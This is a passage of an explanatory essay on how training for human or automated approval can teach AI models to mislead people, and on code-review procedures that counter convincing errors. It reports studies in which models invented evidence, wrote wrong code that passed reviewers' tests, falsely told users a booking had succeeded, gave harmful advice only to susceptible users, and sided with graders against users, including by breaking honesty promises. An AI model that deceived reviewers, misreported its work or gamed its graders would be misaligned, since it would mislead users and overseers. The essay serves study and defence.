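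The rewards were automatic substitutes for human approval. For the stories, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, the judges had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between the judges themselves.

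The team then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Judges earned more when they were right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved (*f*), before and after |
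|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, QuALITY reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The increases in false approvals given in the abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%, are percentage points, taken from the first and third rows. In relative terms, judges approved about 60% more of the wrong answers than before. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions.

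The other two columns show where the extra approvals went. Approving more programs raises the error rate if they are wrong and lowers it if they are correct. On the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so if correctness stayed flat, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the QuALITY reward model, the error rate rose to over 50%, a much larger increase than in approvals, so the judges must also have rejected more correct answers.

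The judges did check the programs. They spent slightly longer on those from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Even so, nine of the ten programming judges made more mistakes on the trained model's programs.

### How the trained models convinced people

On the stories, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, the model defended one answer throughout and supported it with plausible statistics or selected quotations. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

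On the programming task, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's, but it passed every test the judge tried. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so judges relied more on their tests and less on reading the logic. It made fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

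A control experiment suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding them for the right answer or for passing all the tests. Correctness then improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On programming, the judges also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

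The team also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe. The probe did little better than guessing, although the same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The models had only 7 billion weights, and ten students are a small sample for generalising about code reviewers. No human rater had scored the two tests used as the programming reward, so that part of the study optimised a prediction of what people would approve. The most serious objection concerns what the story models and their graders were allowed to read.

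### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* in December 2025. They had planned to build on the original experiment, and they reproduced its main pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the model's reward rose during training while its accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers, and the published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. These results led the researchers to inspect the code.

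They found that the reward models were never given the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not check claims about the plot and could favour only arguments that sounded right. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

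The model under training saw very little of the story either. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages did not. So in most cases the model had to guess the answer and could improve only its argument.

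They reran the Chatbot Arena version with both problems fixed. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't process a full-length passage. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories.

| Run | Model | Story | Accuracy after training | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
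|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2 | Mostly missing | About 50% | Yes |
| New model and instructions | Llama 3.1 | Mostly missing | Near chance | No |
| All changes | Llama 3.1 | Complete | 72% | No |

With every change in place, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so training for a reward that wasn't specific to this task made the model much more accurate. The original model did no better than chance (50%), which means it learned nothing about being right.

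In the middle row, the reward hacking disappeared while the information was still missing, so the change of model or instructions must have mattered too. The critics' summary nevertheless attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions, but argue that the original result is fragile whichever was responsible. Their definition of hacking also requires accuracy to fall, so it excludes a model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments improved, even though people might well find that model's wrong answers more convincing. The rerun had no human judges, so it could not test this.

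Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain with the QuALITY reward model, although it had the same blind spot, or rerun the programming experiment. They had an academic budget, and each story run occupied eight large processors for about three days. They found milder problems of the same kind in the programming experiment. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit and lost their endings, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

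### The reply, and how much of each case stands

The original team replied in the first version of the critique. They said the reward models were flawed by design, because the study was about what happens under flawed supervision. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that any training on human preferences involves a reward that a model can exploit. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long text. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

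The point about time has some merit. A 5,000-token story is about 3,700 words, and a judge reading at an ordinary speed would get through perhaps a fifth of it in three minutes. But that judge could still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research on which the design drew had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Hurried reviewers are normal at work, but a company would try to fix an agent that can't read most of the file it is working on.

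The covariance formula for reward training explains both results. A grader without the story gives correct and incorrect answers about the same reward on average, so training doesn't favour correctness and improves whatever the grader can see. Once the grader has the story, correct answers can receive higher rewards, and accuracy rises. The story experiment therefore shows what happens in the extreme case where approval is almost unrelated to correctness. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF, with raters who can check at least some of the claims, would have a similar effect, and the size of its effect is a poor guide to what happens in products.

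Two of the original findings hold up better. People found the trained models' wrong answers more convincing, even though the models were trained only on automatic rewards, and the critique doesn't dispute those judgements. The programming reward also depended partly on correctness, since a program that fails the easiest tests is certainly wrong. Even with that check, and probably some distortion from the length limits, judges approved 18 more of every 100 wrong programs. This result is the closest to code review and most needs a rerun.

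Fluri has since co-authored *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of misaligned behaviour in AI models need better evidence before anyone bases important safety decisions on them.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

The critics consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback can reward misleading behaviour. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, as it apparently did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Carroll had himself helped run an experiment on that danger a year earlier.

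In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, and training then made responses that had earned a thumbs-up more likely and the others less likely. The updated chatbot began the next round.

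One of the four settings closely resembles the nightly import. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to respond badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

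The chatbot had already had safety training and rarely behaved harmfully at the start, except in some conversations where users asked for advice about a risky action. The training method had no special way to search for harmful tactics and relied on the chatbot producing mild versions of them by chance. Still, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, learned it too.

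### Finding the 2% who reward bad advice

In another setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs again. At first, all users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Because that is unrealistic, the researchers then made only some users respond this way, and gave the chatbot a short background on each user that hinted at how dependent the person was. When just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to tell the two groups apart when the backgrounds no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible.

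Training favours this because it earns the most approval. Suppose that the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval 98% of the time, encouraging everyone earns it 2% of the time, and giving each group what it approves of earns it every time. A company watching the approval rate would see it rise from 98% to 100% and could easily mistake this for a small improvement in quality.

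Standard tests would probably not detect the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found no change. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. When the researchers let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that training for approval has distorted its behaviour.

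Two remedies were only partly successful. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

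The main weakness is that the users were language models whose instructions largely determined what they would reward. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many real people behave like them. The researchers acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users have a good experience after following harmful advice, is unrealistic. They didn't use real people because of the cost, and because it could be unethical to expose people to a chatbot that might learn to encourage drug use.

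They pointed instead to the human study by Wen and colleagues. They reasoned that paid raters should be harder to fool than users, so a positive result with raters probably understated the effect on users. After the later critique, that result supports their argument much less.

### Why users are easier to manipulate than paid raters

Williams and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has about the person judging it. A paid rater usually scores a conversation between the model and someone else. The model has no information about the rater, so a misleading tactic raises its score only if it works on raters in general. A user reveals opinions, weaknesses and expertise during the conversation, and the model can adapt to them. Paid raters who chat with the model themselves are less protected from this.

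Users also want something from the response they are judging. Someone who hopes a flight is booked has a reason to like being told it is, while a stranger reading the transcript does not. And the user usually rates the conversation before learning whether the flight was booked.

A developer who reviews a coding agent's work resembles a user in most of these ways. The agent has read the developer's request and often the project's history, and it may be able to tell whether the project has tests. It could learn to handle errors properly in projects with thorough tests and to discard exceptions in projects without them. No experiment has tested this for code review, but the agent could learn this without malice or unusual ability if reviewers approved discarded exceptions more often in projects without thorough tests.

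Some of the differences make developers harder to fool. They can run the code, and they usually care more about whether it works than about having a pleasant conversation. Their colleagues can also inspect the code later.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn a trick that earns reward without having any concept of reward. In one well-known case, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), a researcher at Apollo Research, uses this case to distinguish reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on its conclusion. A reward-seeking model might behave perfectly, for example by declining to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

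This good behaviour is fragile, because it depends on what the model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used that dependence to measure reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the automated grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each copy writes in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the difference between them measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preferences over users'.

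The two preferences had to conflict because, if the documents had described only the grader, a helpful model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

They applied it to successive checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. One of the three coding habits tested was whether to catch an error and return a fallback value or let the program fail, which is very close to the choice in the nightly import.

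The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had promised to be honest, and could complete a task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well, and much less honest when it believed dishonesty would. In a separate experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

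One reason for caution is that these checkpoints had none of the safety training companies normally give models before release. The upward trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the invented documents may have favoured one party in ways the researchers did not notice. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks won't always produce a reward-seeker. It doesn't refute the original finding, because it was a project for a training course and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many respects.

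### Which habits spread

In December 2026, a team led by Teun van der Weij at Apollo Research published a framework for measuring training pressures. The framework may help explain why results differ between models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

To see why, suppose that a company has enough computation for 10,000 training episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 episodes if there are ten kinds, but in only ten episodes if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were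 varied enough.

Similarly, an agent trained on approvals from many projects may gain more from writing confident descriptions and making tidy changes, which can help in every project, than from learning how one company formats its orders. But careful testing also helps in every project, so training on varied projects doesn't by itself favour convincing errors over correct work. The outcome still depends on whether confident, tidy presentation or careful testing earns more approval.

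A habit can also spread because it occurs alongside a rewarded one. Soubki and colleagues saw this even in a very small artificial system that they rewarded only for the quality of its actions. Traits correlated with quality spread, and traits opposed to it declined.

### From automated graders to human approval

The o3 results come from training on automated grading, so they apply only indirectly to human sign-off. The invented documents about users described what developers prefer and merge more often, but the late checkpoints tended to favor the grader's preferences instead. A coding agent with this tendency might write code that passes tests but that its reviewer dislikes. That would lower the approval rate, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. If a company then used reviewers' approvals as the reward, the reviewers would replace the grader, and the agent might favor their preferences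 in the same way. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this.

People are also less consistent than software, so tricks bring less reward on average. A trick that gets a wrong proposal past only 60% of reviewers receives less reward than correct work that 90% of them approve, while an automated grader that always accepts the trick gives it full reward every time. A model may therefore learn fewer tricks from varied reviewers than experiments with a fixed grader suggest.

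The best evidence that such exploits carry over to people is still the disputed programming experiment. Its model trained on two fixed tests for each problem, and its wrong programs then passed new tests that the judges wrote. Training on real users' reactions can also produce reward hacking. Cursor found that Composer learned to avoid risky edits, but this didn't involve persuading anyone to approve an error.

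### The missing experiment

No published study has trained a coding agent on real reviewers' approvals and then compared it with an otherwise identical agent trained on a stronger measure of correctness. Such a study would start both agents from the same model and give them the same realistic tasks, with full access to the code. New reviewers, who didn't know which agent had written each change, would judge the proposals. Experts with more time would determine which proposals were correct, so that the researchers could measure *p*, *t* and *f* separately. Repeating the comparison at several levels of optimisation pressure would show whether accuracy eventually falls as approval continues to rise.

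Such a study would be feasible but would take a lot of reviewing time. To reliably detect a rise in *f* from 30% to 40%, by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 350 wrong proposals from each agent. If one proposal in five is wrong, that means about 1,750 reviews per agent, or 3,500 in total. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 600 hours, about four times the 150 hours of human judging that Wen and colleagues used. Showing reviewers mostly wrong proposals would save time but make the result less realistic, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

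Collecting enough approvals to train the agent would cost far more than the final expert reviews. Cursor and GitHub already have such data from their customers. Either company could train one version of its agent with this data and one without it, then pay experts to check a random sample of each version's user-approved changes for errors.

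## Review procedures that resist convincing errors

A team that buys a coding agent usually has no control over how the vendor trains it, but the team can choose how its own people review the agent's work. A good review procedure lowers the false approval rate *f* without lowering the true approval rate *t* by much. It should also keep working if the vendor trains the agent on the resulting approvals, since the agent may then learn to make the errors that reviewers still miss. Researchers have tested few review procedures on code, and apparently none against a proposer trained to get past them.

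### Plans and size limits

Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, so they probably give plans more thought. Changing a plan also takes little effort, because the agent hasn't done the work yet. If the plan for the nightly import is to "catch parsing errors so that the import can continue", the developer can ask at that point what will happen to the orders that fail to parse.

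A plan can't reveal a mistake the agent makes later, while writing the code. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) also point out that people may accept a plan uncritically because it looks coherent, as they do with other AI output. No published experiment seems to have compared *f* for plans with *f* for single steps.

Training on plan approvals could favour vague plans, because they give a reviewer little to object to. A team can counter this by requiring each plan to state checkable results, such as "the import saves every readable order and lists the others in a report", and then checking the finished code against them. Dangerous commands still need a separate check, because an agent can run one while following a sound plan.

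Limiting the size of a change is a more familiar remedy. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. 60% said this had become more common since the arrival of AI-assisted coding, and 13% said it had become less common. Only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks large pull requests, and 11% put such a rule among their two most helpful strategies.

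These are opinions about helpfulness, not measurements of missed errors. Better evidence comes from the earlier finding that developers accept more incorrect revisions when the code is complex. Smaller changes are often simpler, so a size limit probably lowers *f* somewhat.

A strict limit on the size of a change could also backfire by favouring the faulty fix to the nightly import, which is only a few lines long. A proper repair that stores the damaged orders and sends a warning would be longer. An agent could also learn to divide a flawed change into parts that each look sound. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees already had trouble with interdependent pull requests that were open at the same time, because it was impossible to know what merging any one of them would do. If a team imposes a limit, someone should still check the combined result against the plan.

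### Tests before explanations

An agent's description directs the reviewer's attention, so a reviewer who reads it first may overlook what it leaves out. The reviewer can instead start from the original request, decide which cases matter, look at the tests, and read the description last. For the nightly import, the reviewer might write down "if one order is damaged, save the others and report the damaged one" before reading the phrase "handling malformed records gracefully".

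GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* (2026) recommends that reviewers first look for changes that weaken the automated checks, such as deleted tests or lower coverage thresholds, because an agent whose code fails a test can remove the test. It then recommends that they trace the most important path through the code from input to output and require a new test that fails on the old code.

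Requiring a new test is sensible, but a test that checks only whether the import finishes would meet the requirement, because it fails on the old code and passes on the faulty fix. The reviewer, not the agent, therefore has to decide what the test should check.

GitHub presents this as practical advice and doesn't measure its effect. Explanations did not improve accuracy in the assertion experiment, so reviewers might lose little by postponing them, but nobody seems to have tested whether reading the description last catches more errors. Reviewers do want context. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 26% chose more information about the author's intent as one of the two most helpful strategies, making it the second most popular choice. The person who requested the change can supply much of this information, so reviewers can get it without reading the agent's assessment of its own work.

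Having reviewers form expectations before they see the work should hold up fairly well against a trained proposer, because the proposer can't influence those expectations. But if reviewers always try the same few cases, the proposer can learn to pass those, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Reviewers should therefore vary the cases they try.

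### Committing to an answer first

A stricter procedure makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

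Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants either had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
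| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have rejected more correct ones. These averages imply that agreement with correct suggestions (*t*) fell from about 72% to 67%, while agreement with wrong ones (*f*) fell by about 16 percentage points, raising the ratio *t*/*f* from about 1.1 to 1.4. People became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

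The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing first works better than waiting. Participants rated these designs as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Later experiments have tried other ways to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of the AI's explanation while they looked for the shortest path through a network (264 participants) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 participants). It reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

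Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to plans. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready. Some identified the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so choosing between the two by user ratings would have led to the less effective one.

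None of these experiments involved code. A developer can't be expected to write a whole solution before reading the agent's, but could take a minute to write down the right result for one or two awkward inputs, which the agent can't influence. A question about the plan's assumptions is easier to evade, because the agent writes the plan and could learn to hide the doubtful assumption. People may also start to complete any forced step without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions averaged 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still be thinking by the hundredth prompt.

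### Hiding the author

In the Microsoft experiment described earlier, engineers rated the same code more highly when it carried a senior colleague's name. Hiding the submitter's name would stop an agent's change from benefiting from that person's reputation. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tried this at Google in 2019 with a browser extension that removed authors' names (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). Using the extension, 300 engineers reviewed 5,217 changes, while a control group reviewed 1,935 in the usual way.

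Even with names hidden, engineers correctly guessed the author 77% of the time in ordinary reviews, most often from the part of the codebase or the nature of the change. They guessed correctly in only 5% of "readability" reviews, for which Google randomly assigns someone to check that the code follows good practice in its programming language. Hiding names did not significantly change the time spent reviewing or the odds that a change later had to be rolled back. Reviewers chose to reveal the name in only about 1% of cases.

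The procedure therefore adds little burden, but there is no evidence that it lowers *f*. The study did not test whether reviewers became less biased or found more bugs, and errors that nobody notices don't lead to rollbacks. Hiding the author can also remove useful information, since some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees use the author's record to help decide how closely to read a change. It would hardly affect a trained agent, which can still make the code, tests and description more convincing.

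### Second reviewers and rotation

Requiring two approvals lowers *f*, but it also lowers *t*, because each reviewer rejects some correct work. As with AI reviewers, the benefit depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors.

The earlier reviewer approves 90% of correct proposals, 90% of convincing errors and 10% of plain errors. Convincing errors make up a quarter of the agent's wrong proposals before training and five eighths afterwards. The table compares this reviewer alone, two such reviewers, and a pair in which the second person runs the code on awkward inputs and so approves only 30% of convincing errors. In both pairs, the two people are assumed to decide independently on each kind of proposal.

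| Approval required from | *t* | *f* before training | *f* after training | *t*/*f* before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.0, 1.5 |
| Two similar reviewers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 3.9, 1.6 |
| Two reviewers with different methods | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10.8, 4.7 |

Two similar reviewers reduce *f* only to 0.21, because both approve most of the convincing errors. If their misses had been unrelated to the kind of error, *f* would have fallen to 0.09. After training, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. A second reviewer who uses a different method helps far more and rejects the same amount of good work. Further training could still favour errors that get past both reviewers, but there should be fewer of them.

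The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's verdict. In the flight simulator, people who worked in pairs followed as many wrong directions as people who worked alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent is often the only person who examines its code. Adding even one independent reviewer would therefore be an improvement for many teams.

Independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors appear in both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all errors, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 16 between them, so they missed about 4. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

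Rotation, in which different people review the same agent's work over time, mainly protects against errors that fool particular people. It doesn't help with errors that nearly everyone misses. Suppose a trick fools one reviewer in five, and reviewers approve correct work 90% of the time. If the agent can tell who will review its work, it can use the trick only on the reviewers who fall for it, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues gave bad advice only to the users who rewarded it. If the team instead picks a reviewer at random after the agent submits its work, the trick succeeds only 20% of the time, so correct work earns far more reward.

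Google's readability reviews show that a large company can assign reviewers at random, but there seems to be no study of whether this reduces missed errors. Randomly assigned reviewers also know less about the code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 30% of developers had instead narrowed the range of code they review, which ranked third of eight ways to manage attention. A team could compromise by keeping an expert as the first reviewer and rotating the second.

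### Planting known errors

A team that adopts any of these procedures still needs to check whether *f* has fallen. It can do this by adding proposals it knows are wrong to the review queue, counting how many the reviewers approve, and removing them before they take effect.

Airports already do this with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat to about 2.9% of images.

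The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in 1,184 covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Projected threats can therefore measure a real skill. They also let screeners learn about their misses, which ordinary work seldom does, and make threats more common, so screeners should be less likely to miss them.

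Suppose that a software team plants 100 errors and its reviewers approve 30 of them. The estimated miss rate is 30%, and its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. Halving the width of that interval would take 400 planted errors.

The team can use the miss rate to estimate how many of the agent's own errors got through. If reviewers caught 42 real errors and miss 30% of all errors, the agent made about 42 / 0.7 = 60 errors, and about 18 got through. At a miss rate of 21%, about 11 would have got through, and at 39%, about 27.

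The miss rate doesn't show how much correct work the reviewers reject. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms from the airport's data, so they could not tell how much of a high score came from suspicion and how much from skill. A software team can avoid this problem by also planting proposals it knows to be correct and using them to measure *t*.

Scoring individuals reliably takes a lot of data. At the airport, each screener's score needed about 100 events to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took 159 to 324 events, depending on the period. Few developers could review that many planted errors on top of their work. Reviewing 100 planted errors across a whole team, at ten minutes each, would take about 17 hours,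 plus the time to create them.

### When planted errors are too easy

Planted errors understate *f* if they are easier to spot than the agent's own. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected 79% of the real items in covert tests and a higher share of projected threats. One reason may be that many projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a piece of baggage.

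Familiarity can have the same effect. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projected threats rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

Take the single reviewer from the table on second reviewers, whose real *f* is 30% before the agent's training. If only 5% of the planted errors are convincing, the measured miss rate will be

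0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%.

Training then doubles the real *f* to 60%, but the same planted errors still give an estimate of 14%. Planting more of them would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 60%.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a study of 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland, shows how different planted bugs can be from natural ones. The students described a program in words, an AI model wrote it, and the system ran it against hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the system asked the same model to add a realistic bug, and gave the student a version that compiled but failed a test. One injected bug replaced `count++`, which adds one to a counter, with `count += 2`.

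When the first program a student saw had an injected bug, the student's next response fixed it 90% of the time, compared with 51% for natural bugs. Students who edited the code typically changed 4 characters to fix an injected bug and 24 to fix a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison of difficulty, because the system added bugs only to programs that already worked, while natural bugs often came from a misunderstanding of the task. The students also knew to expect mistakes and could see which tests had failed, so the study measured how well they repaired bugs, not whether they would have noticed them.

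A team that asks a model to break working code is likely to get similar small mistakes. To imitate convincing errors, the team would also need to filter the bugs differently. The classroom system kept bugs that failed its tests, but a convincing error in a pull request often passes the project's tests and fails only a stronger check.

The most realistic planted errors are the agent's own past mistakes, adapted so that reviewers don't recognise them. It is better to collect these by having experts check a random sample of all proposals, approved and rejected, than to take them only from approved changes that later failed. Reviewers have already missed the errors in those changes, so using only them would make the measured *f* too high. The team has to keep replacing the planted errors, because a new version of the agent may make different mistakes. The planted set will still lack errors that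 even the experts miss, so the true *f* may be somewhat higher than the estimate.

### Loosening review in stages

Checking every proposal closely is expensive, so an organisation may want to start with strict review and relax it as the proposer builds up a good record. For example, a clinic that lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments might require a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians would review the system's decisions after they took effect, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

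Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is *e* and they would notice every error, the chance of this is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3%, so a clean record does not rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. If the physicians notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to nearly 6%. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with a clean record by this 5% standard. The sample of 20 only illustrates what a weekly check might involve.

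| Prescriptions reviewed with no error found | Physicians notice every error | They notice 70% | They notice 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

One clean weekly sample of this size is very weak evidence, but several weeks of samples together could reveal a lasting problem. The clinic could also let the AI choose only from a short list of mild treatments, which would limit the harm from any one mistake without depending on physicians' vigilance. Reviewing decisions afterwards protects the patient less, but the physician may learn how the treatment worked, which nobody could know when approving it.

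An agent's good record is informative only if the agent and its tasks stay much the same. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so 100 approvals of one version could be out of date the same day. A team that uses staged review should return to an earlier stage after any substantial change to the agent or its tasks.

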